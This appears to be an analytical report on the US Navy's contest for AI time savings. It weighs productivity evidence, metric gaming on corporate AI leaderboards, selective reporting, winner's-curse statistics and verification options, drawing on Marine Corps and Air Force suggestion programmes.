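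This is weak evidence that productivity stayed flat. The evaluators say that productivity was not a key aim and that they collected little data on it. Six colleagues would also be unlikely to notice a gain of 3% or 4% in someone else's work.

The DWP trial, with its estimated saving of 19 minutes a day, is more encouraging about how people used the time. Users reported shifting from routine work to project delivery, strategic planning and support for senior leaders. But all of them worked in central offices. Jobcentre staff, who deal with the public, had no access to Copilot during the trial. The evaluation did not measure whether more strategic planning at headquarters eventually helps claimants, which would be very hard to do.

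In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI is likely to affect, including office clerks, accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. Then they compared how pay and hours changed after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 for chatbot users and for similar people who did not use chatbots. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as users having always been better paid, but it assumes that pay and hours would have changed in the same way for both groups without chatbots.

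Chatbot users' pay and hours did not diverge from those of non-users. In the 2026 version of the study, which used records up to December 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or reported large benefits.

One reason is that the time savings were small. According to the 2025 version, users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week, whereas randomised trials in some of the same occupations often found productivity gains above 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the trials focused on the occupations with the most to gain, and that ordinary workplaces lack the favourable conditions of an experiment. At the Danish rate, the 1.9 million people in the Wharton calculation would save about 111 million hours a year instead of 682 million, even if all of them used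 AI.

AI also created work. Of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, 35% involved checking AI output or handling ethics and compliance, and about 26% involved integrating the tools into the workplace. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot had extra work because of chatbots, mostly from monitoring and responding to their pupils' use of AI. An office that counts only the time its AI users save would miss this extra work.

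But pay and hours do not measure output. If a Danish clerk spends a saved hour on other useful work, the employer gains while the clerk's recorded pay and hours stay the same. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not test whether firms produced more, and productivity may have risen. Their result does suggest that employers had not used the saved time to cut their wage bills, even though Danish firms can hire and fire fairly easily. The Navy, with its fixed military pay and posts, should expect shorter tasks to save even less cash.

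Surveys of firms come closer to measuring output. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Many of these firms had adopted generative AI but perceived little effect on employment or revenue per worker. Fortune similarly reported in June 2026 that analysts thought AI was saving workers up to an hour a day but raising productivity modestly or not at all. The analysts attributed the weak gains to low adoption. Fortune cites Census Bureau figures showing that only 19.5% of American businesses, and 36.1% of establishments with more than 250 employees, were using AI in May.

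Low adoption is a good explanation for flat national figures, because the one business in five that uses AI cannot move the average much. It does not explain well why firms that have adopted AI still see little change. A likelier reason is what economists call a productivity J-curve, a temporary dip while staff learn the tools and firms reorganise. Earlier technologies followed the same pattern, but it can also be used to excuse a tool that never raises productivity, so anyone who relies on this explanation should give a date by which the gains ought to appear.

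This evidence is also dated. The British and Danish data come mostly from late 2024 and early 2025, when AI at work usually meant a chatbot that drafted text. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The studies are therefore a poor guide to how much time agents can save, but a better guide to how easily saved time gets lost, because that depends much more on how offices organise their work than on the model.

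The Danish results offer some support for the Navy's approach. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and trained people to use it, 28% of workers used chatbots daily and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Where employers did none of the three, only 7% used them daily. The March memo and GenAI.mil provide all three. But employers chose their own policies, so part of the difference may come from other traits of workplaces that take AI seriously.

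### The Navy's own measures of outcomes

The Navy already has measures for its technology spending that cover more than time saved. Its World-Class Alignment Metrics are meant to link data about a system to the missions it supports. According to ExecutiveGov, the five metrics include time lost, customer satisfaction and operational resilience (roughly, how well a system keeps working when something goes wrong). Time lost is the closest to what the challenge measures. A purchasing system that saved clerks an hour a day but crashed every week would do well on that metric but badly on resilience.

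These metrics are part of the Innovation Adoption Kit, the Navy's guidance for moving a technology from pilot to general use. A technology passes through evaluation, scaling and full service before the Navy retires it. In July 2026, Fanelli told a conference that the Navy uses outcome-driven metrics to determine whether a technology outperforms the system already in place, MeriTalk reported. He wants technologies to move through the stages in about 18 months to two years, whereas the department's own development projects once took as long as 17 years. Retirement matters most for cash because the Navy stops paying to run the old system.

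The data and AI strategy that Acting Secretary of the Navy Hung Cao signed that month uses a different main measure, mean time to effect. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, this is the average time it takes for newly captured data to lead to a result on the battlefield. The Navy wants to reduce it.

Time to effect measures delay, so the petty officer's saving might not change it. Suppose a sensor records a weak pump on Monday, the summary goes out on Friday, and a mechanic fixes the pump the following Wednesday. If the Navy applied the measure to repairs, the time to effect would be nine days. It would still be nine days if the petty officer wrote the summary in 90 minutes instead of 240 but sent it out on the same Friday. A short daily summary could cut it to five or six days. If the daily summaries took more of the petty officer's time in total, the change would count as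 a loss in the contest, even though it would be a gain under the strategy.

The U.S. Navy promises in its press release that the efficiencies from the strategy will return "time, funding, and personnel" to mission priorities. The challenge can provide evidence only about time, because funding and personnel become available for other uses when someone cuts a budget line or reassigns a post.

Fanelli told GovCIO Media & Research that the Navy compares cost as well as duration with earlier baselines, which comes closer to a true ROI. If the contest also collected costs, the organisers could at least calculate what share of the saved time must be put to good use for an entry to break even, which was 17% in the petty officer's example.

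The strategy may also help the department pursue the contest's best ideas. It orders the department to keep an inventory of AI use cases and rank them by feasibility, impact and alignment with its missions, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy*. A new AI War Council, due by the end of December 2026, is to set priorities among use cases. By July, Ciro Lopez was acting chief data and AI officer, the post Wagner held when he signed the March memo.

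The Navy has not announced whether contest entries will feed into the inventory. If they do, the time saved in an entry will help the council judge feasibility, because it shows that the method worked at least once. To judge impact, the council would need to know what the petty officer did with the two hours saved.

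## What a contest with a scoreboard rewards

Navy officials want the challenge to supply ideas for an inventory. They also hope it will uncover good ways of using AI and get more people to try the tools. Fanelli told SIGNAL Media that he would also like to "really tally the inefficiency that we run out of our building".

A contest suits the first two jobs much better than the third. Suppose 1,000 offices try AI on their weekly paperwork, and the 50 that do best enter the contest, each truly saving 150 minutes a week. The organisers have 50 good methods, whatever happened in the other 950 offices. If another 500 offices try AI because of the scoreboard, the contest has also motivated people, even if some of the scoreboard's figures are wrong.

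The total time saved depends mostly on the offices that never entered. The 50 entries add up to 125 hours a week. The scoreboard would look the same whether each of the other 950 offices saved an hour a week, for a total of 1,075 hours, or lost ten minutes, for a net loss of about 33 hours.

### The Navy's case for a contest

Fanelli believes that inventive users are already at work all over the department, and that headquarters should find them and spread their methods. The Marine Corps made the same argument more fully when it launched its own contest. Its *Announcement of the United States Marine Corps (USMC) Innovation Challenge* (2025) describes Marines whose technical skills go well beyond their official specialities, and who had no permanent place to meet and share what they knew. Shaele Baker, the civilian who automated purchase-card approvals, fits that description. She is a resource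 specialist, so nobody looking for a software developer would have thought of asking her, but a contest lets people like her identify themselves.

Praise from senior officials gives people who have saved time with AI a reason to say so. Without it, a clerk who has cut a four-hour report to 90 minutes may keep quiet, because the likely result of speaking up is more work or an awkward question about whether the rules allowed it. Praise may also encourage the much larger group who have not tried AI. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that people are rigid in how they do things and that without an incentive to try something new, "most of us won't".

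Fanelli also told GovCIO Media & Research that Senior Chief Silkworth-Mallory's figures make her work "easier to scale". A squadron commander who hears only that a prompt is wonderful can't tell whether it is worth ten hours of set-up. A rough figure is good enough for that decision. If the entry reports a saving of 150 minutes a week, the commander can assume that half of it is exaggeration and still see that the squadron would recover those ten hours in eight weeks.

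### When minutes become the target

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Goodhart's 1984 observation, made about British monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials try to use it to control something. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In an office with no contest, minutes saved are a fair sign of a useful method, because nobody gains by inflating them. A contest that recognizes people for minutes saved gives them a reason to raise the number by any means, including some that don't help the Navy.

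An entrant could report a larger saving by skimming the AI's draft instead of checking it, or by happening to take the baseline in a busy week. A ranking by time saved also favours offices that were slow to begin with. One ship might already have cut the time it spends on its maintenance summary to 100 minutes without AI, while another still takes 240. If AI brings both down to 90 minutes, the first crew can claim 10 minutes saved and the second 150, so the crew that was already efficient ranks far lower.

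Some good ideas have no baseline for measuring time saved. The U.S. Army's *Game On* describes a contest in which Army and Air Force contracting staff submitted ways of using AI. One standout entry turned training slides into podcasts of eight to 20 minutes. The podcasts may teach people a great deal, but presumably nobody was making them by hand before, so there is no time saving to report.

Goodhart's law applied at technology companies in 2026, when rankings scored staff by how much AI they used. The rankings usually counted tokens, which are fragments of text about four characters long. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracked more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). Some staff kept AI agents working for hours to raise their totals.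 Over 30 days, the company's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens, and the top user's tokens alone could have cost $1.4 million at list prices. The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the press reported it.

Amazon's Kirorank dashboard scored activity on the company's coding platform. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that some employees set AI agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly told them, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." One employee quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated* had cheated after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon had said that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but Roytburg reports that several employees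 thought managers were watching anyway. A Navy contest that offers only recognition may still put participants under pressure.

By June the fashion had reversed. Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*, reported that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use of AI.

One defence of the leaderboards is that they probably raised use. Amazon said it closed Kirorank because the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. A long-serving Meta engineer quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* suspected that Meta's real aim was also to increase use. If a contest only has to get people to try AI, some wasted prompts may be acceptable.

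Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, measured the benefit and the waste from an AI usage quota at a large medical-device company in China. In March 2025 the company opened an AI assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production, and only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to send 200 queries a month and threatened those who fell short with a warning and then a fine. In April, 31.2% of the employees used the assistant for the first time, and another 9.1% followed in May. But 31% of the queries repeated an earlier one or had nothing to do with work. Among people who used the assistant, 12% sent exactly 200 queries, and only 5% sent more than 220.

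Three months later, the company lowered the target to 100. Its branches made the change at different times, and some never did, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut the average employee's queries by 29 a month, or 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and the number of useful queries hardly changed. Among sales staff, the only group with individual performance data, monthly sales rose by 7%.

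That rise looks too large for the time involved, since 29 queries take less than two and a half hours a month even at five minutes each. Better-run branches may have changed the target sooner, although sales had followed similar paths beforehand. The finding about queries is more reliable because it comes from the text of the queries.

The Navy's measure, minutes saved, is better than counting tokens or queries because it is closer to what the Navy wants. The Chinese company's experience suggests that a contest can get people started, provided the organisers read the submissions and change the rules when they see gaming.

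Rewarding people for keeping costs down can also make them stop too early. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, ran a simulation in which one AI model did the work and another played the employee supervising it. They told some simulated employees to keep the work going and others to get a correct result at the lowest cost. On a set of software repairs, the second group used 9,400 tokens per task, against 21,100 for the first, and succeeded about as often (48.2% against 48.8%). But on the hardest repairs, the second group succeeded only 25.0% of the time, against 39.8% for the first. The second group saved tokens by stopping early, which probably cut off useful revisions.

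The simulated employees were following instructions, so the experiment does not show how people respond to a prize. But a petty officer trying to climb a scoreboard is similarly tempted to stop checking too soon, which does the most damage on difficult work.

Xu and colleagues propose rewarding results that someone else has verified and penalising people who approve defective ones. The penalty depends on how likely an audit is to catch the defect:

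Chance of being caught × penalty = harm done by the defect

With that penalty, an employee who lets a defect through loses as much, on average, as everyone else does, and so has reason to check as carefully as the organisation would want. The contest's organisers could deduct the penalty as time from an entrant's score. If a bad summary wastes five hours of other people's time and auditors catch one in ten, each one they catch should take 50 hours off the score. This assumes that entrants weigh the odds rationally and that the Navy is willing to audit summaries after awarding the prizes.

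### The failures that nobody enters

Entrants choose what to report, and if they report only savings, the total can be impressive even when AI has saved no time. Suppose AI makes no difference to a weekly task, and 1,000 offices time it once by hand and once with AI. Because some weeks are busier than others, the measured differences scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, so about two-thirds of them fall within 40 minutes of zero. About half the offices will appear to have saved time.

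If only the offices with an apparent saving of more than 40 minutes enter, the portal receives about 159 entries, with an average claimed saving of 61 minutes. Together these offices claim to save 161 hours a week when the true total is zero, even though all of them reported honestly.

This is selective reporting. The Navy can reply that it asked for good methods, not a survey, and that the next office to try a useless method will soon discover that it doesn't work. This is a good reply if the goal is to find methods, though every office that copies a useless one loses the time it spent setting it up.

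Reports of failed tests would also help people decide what to try. If 30 offices have struggled to make AI reconcile two lists of spare parts, another office considering the same task would benefit from knowing that. The organisers could ask commands to register each test in the portal before starting it, and to record the result whether or not it succeeds. They could estimate the total productivity gain by timing ordinary work at 100 randomly chosen offices, including ones that never entered.

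The government's best-known recent tally of savings shows the risk of adding up unchecked claims. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting organisation, listed its savings on a public web page called the Wall of Receipts. One item was $1.76 billion from ending a contract for computer support at military medical facilities. According to Defense News' *DOGE said it saved $1.7 billion by terminating a military health IT* (2026), officials at the Defense Health Agency told GAO that nothing was saved, because they had not cancelled anything or removed any work. Columbia Gorge News reports that GAO also found lease savings overstated by more than $80 million. DOGE had not given GAO enough information to verify the method behind 96% of the claimed grant savings.

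DOGE said it calculated contract savings by subtracting the money already committed from a contract's total value. That method includes money the government might never have spent, much as an inflated baseline includes hours nobody would have worked. The Navy's figures should be better because they come from the people who do the work, but they will need an outside check before anyone announces a total.

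### Why the winning figure shrinks

The entry at the top of a scoreboard is usually overstated, even when nobody games the measure and every team reports. Suppose 100 teams each truly save 120 minutes a week, and the error in their measurements has a standard deviation of 40 minutes. Most reports will fall between 80 and 160 minutes, but a few teams will be very lucky. The highest of 100 such figures lies, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the middle:

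120 + 2.5 × 40 = 220 minutes

The winning team used the same method as everyone else and was lucky in its two timings. If it measured again, its result would probably fall back towards 120. The exaggeration grows with the number of teams, and with 1,000 the top figure would be about 250. If each of the 100 teams instead averaged four separate comparisons, the error would halve and the top figure would fall to about 170.

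In practice, some methods really are better than others. Suppose the true savings also vary between teams, again with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The reported figures then have a standard deviation of about 57 minutes (the square root of 40² + 40²), and the best of 100 will be about 262 minutes. Half of the variation reflects real differences and half is error, so the best estimate of the winner's true saving gives up half of its lead over the average:

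120 + ½ × (262 − 120) = 191 minutes

The winning figure is therefore 71 minutes too high, but the winning method does save 71 minutes more than the average one. A contest can still identify good methods from noisy scores. The scores mislead only people who take the winning figure literally, for instance by multiplying 262 minutes by the number of ships.

The organisers could correct for this by timing the ten best entries again, over four comparisons each, and ignoring the original figures. But choosing the highest of the ten new results would bring back some of the problem. If all ten methods were equally good, the highest result would still overstate the time saved by about 31 minutes. A careful organiser would use one repeat trial to choose the winner and another to measure how much time the winning method saves.

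### Degrees of verification

Each way of checking a claimed saving catches different errors:

| Evidence | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant's word | Two times and a description of the task | Honest mistakes and exaggeration |
| A supervisor's signature | Someone who knows the work finds the claim believable | The supervisor may have timed nothing, and shares the credit |
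| System logs | Times that nobody has to remember | Work done outside the system, and the quality of the result |
| Repetition in a second unit | The method works for people who did not invent it | Other changes in that unit during the same weeks |
| A randomised trial | Busy weeks and other changes no longer favour one method | Whether the result holds in other offices |

On the published evidence, the challenge does not require independent confirmation of an entrant's claims, since one person could supply both the timings and the judgement of quality. A method counts as "replicable" if another unit could repeat it, even if none has. The organisers may carry out further checks that they have not published.

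How much evidence an entry needs depends on how the Navy will use it. The entrant's word is enough for a mention in a newsletter, and a signature supported by logs might be enough for a prize. A second unit should repeat a method before the Navy recommends it to every ship. A randomised trial makes sense when officials plan to cut posts or budgets based on a figure.

The Pentagon has checked ideas thoroughly when it paid for them. Federal law allows the defence secretary to give service members cash for suggestions that contribute to efficiency (govinfo, *Cash awards for disclosures, suggestions, inventions, and scientific achievements*). In 1991, auditors examined all 34 suggestion awards of more than $10,000 from the department's previous two fiscal years, worth about $580,000. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on the Audit of Internal Controls over DoD Major Suggestion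 Awards* (1992) found no weaknesses. Three to ten independent panels had reviewed each suggestion, cost analysts had evaluated every award, and the department had adopted every idea it paid for.

One Air Force employee received $13,440 for proposing competitive purchasing that saved about $2 million in its first year. The award was $3,700 for the first $100,000 of benefit plus 0.5% of the rest. Overstating the benefit by $1 million would therefore have earned the employee another $5,000, which is a good reason to have cost analysts check the estimates.

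The audit covered only the largest awards and tested procedures more than savings. The auditors verified signatures, adoption dates and calculations. Awards were generally based on estimates of the first year's benefit, and the audit report describes no later attempt to measure what each idea had saved.

Smaller awards were far more common. The Air Force's IDEA programme paid between $200 and $10,000 per idea, depending on validated first-year savings or intangible benefits. *Facts, testimony bust IDEA myths* (Rowden, 2009) reports that the programme received almost 35,000 ideas from 2004 to 2008 and accepted nearly half. One employee won $10,000 for a way to cut the cost of pilots' oxygen masks. Approval took three weeks, which suggests that thorough checking can be quick when an idea is simple and well described.

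Rowden reports savings of more than $537 million since 2004 and awards of close to $10 million, or about $54 saved for every dollar paid. Wiles (2008), in *You can change the Air Force with one IDEA*, reports $55 million in savings and $1.3 million in awards over about ten months, or about $42 saved for every dollar paid. Both articles come from Air Force public affairs staff who were encouraging people to take part, and the ratios leave out the cost of evaluating thousands of ideas. The number of accepted ideas is better evidence that the programme worked, because it shows that inviting suggestions produced many that the Air Force thought worth using.

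Burdensome evaluation also puts people off. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force later merged IDEA with two similar programmes, partly to make submitting ideas simpler. The Navy could keep entry easy and save thorough checks for finalists.

### LOOKOUT AI as a test of "replicable"

Lieutenant Jonathan Shepherd's maintenance tool, LOOKOUT AI, shows how much another unit needs before it can repeat a method, though the tool is not a known contest entry. It scores each of a ship's maintenance jobs against a rubric and puts the urgent ones at the top of the list. Before that, prioritising the jobs often meant a long manual review, according to *Navy Lieutenant Recognized for Innovative AI Maintenance Tool 'LOOKOUT AI'* (Mercer, 2026).

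It is easy to copy because it deals with a kind of list that other warships also keep and runs on the War Data Platform, an existing military data system. Shepherd built it with tools the Navy already had, at no extra cost and without a new contract. Another command should be able to get both the software and the data.

The rubric will be harder to transfer, because it is specific to a class of ship. Rules that rank a destroyer's jobs sensibly may rank a minesweeper's badly, so someone has to write and test a new set for each class. Most officers who might copy Shepherd lack his master's degree in operations research, the mathematical study of decisions. He is also due to move to a staff job in Washington, and any part of the method that only he knows will leave with him.

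In spring 2026, when Mercer wrote, the tool was still at Naval Surface Force Atlantic, the command where Shepherd developed it. Captain Todd Zenner, who directs the command's analytics group, said it "isn't fully developed yet" but already beat the standard way of sorting jobs. He gave no times and no comparison of the two rankings.

In a fair test, a maintenance officer who has never met Shepherd would use the tool with only its written instructions. Experienced engineers would rank the same 50 jobs without seeing the tool's answer. The testers would record how long the officer took and how many of the engineers' ten most urgent jobs appeared in the tool's top ten. If the officer had to call Shepherd to make the tool work, the written use case would be incomplete, however much time the tool saved.

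The Navy gave Shepherd a Commendation Medal in April without publishing any figure for time saved, so it can evidently recognise a promising idea without ranking it by the minutes it saves.

### Scoring by use elsewhere

The Marine Corps contests on which the Navy modelled its challenge do not rank people by minutes either, and they have long attracted ideas. A logistics contest drew over 300 proposals, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Logistics Innovation Challenges Results Announcement* (2016). The *Commandants Innovation Challenge Results Announcement* reports 129 proposals for the first Commandant's Innovation Challenge, and *2nd Quarter Commandants Innovation Challenge* (2019) reports 76 for a single quarterly round. The contests covered different subjects, so the falling numbers don't show that interest declined.

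Winning could lead to work at a Navy engineering centre as well as a certificate. *Carderock's MAKE Lab hosts Marine Corps Innovation Challenge winners* (Daglis, 2017) describes winners at one such centre, where a second lieutenant worked on a device for counting rounds of ammunition.

The current Marine Corps contest, which opened in September 2025, is permanent. Commands post problems, and Marines and civilians form teams to solve them, during working hours if their commanders agree. A commander or senior staff member can sponsor a team, and the sponsor tells the team which features the solution needs. Teams share their code in a common repository. A council assesses the results and passes successful ones to organisations that can spread them. Sponsorship is a useful safeguard because it makes a team less likely to save time on something nobody wants.

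The U.S. Marine Corps published the first results almost a year later, in its *Announcement of the Results of the First USMC Innovation Challenge* (2026). The council chose winners for technical accomplishment, reach and fit with the contest's theme of automating office work with Microsoft's low-code tools. Captain Robert Werner received $1,000 for a program that flags problems in equipment records, and Sergeant Jalen Taite received $450 for one that tracks training. The announcement does not report hours saved for any project. Four of the five honoured projects came from one large formation, II Marine Expeditionary Force, which may have had more talent or more encouragement to enter.

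The Marine Corps publishes the winning programs on the contest's portal and planned an online roadshow where their makers would demonstrate them. It has not reported how many other units have adopted them. Such a count would give the Navy a better score than the inventor's own saving:

Score = average net time saved in other units × number of other units still using the method after three months

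Under this rule, a method that saves its inventor 200 minutes a week but is never copied scores zero, while one that saves 20 minutes a week in each of 50 other units scores 1,000. The rule also addresses several of the earlier objections, because other units would do the timing and a lucky first measurement would no longer count.

People could game this score too. A senior officer might order units to adopt a favourite method, or friends in two squadrons might adopt each other's. That is harder than producing one favourable timing, because the units have to keep using the method for three months. The rule would also be unfair to specialists, because even an excellent tool for reactor maintenance has few possible users. The organisers could judge specialist tools separately, or count the share of eligible units that adopt a tool instead of the number.

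Sergeant Blake Owen's winning program, DutyNext, would probably do well on such a score. It draws up fair duty rosters that account for leave, rank and exercises, a task many units have. It may save little time in any one unit, so it could finish low in a contest for the greatest individual time saving. The Marine Corps gave Owen an endorsement letter but no cash.
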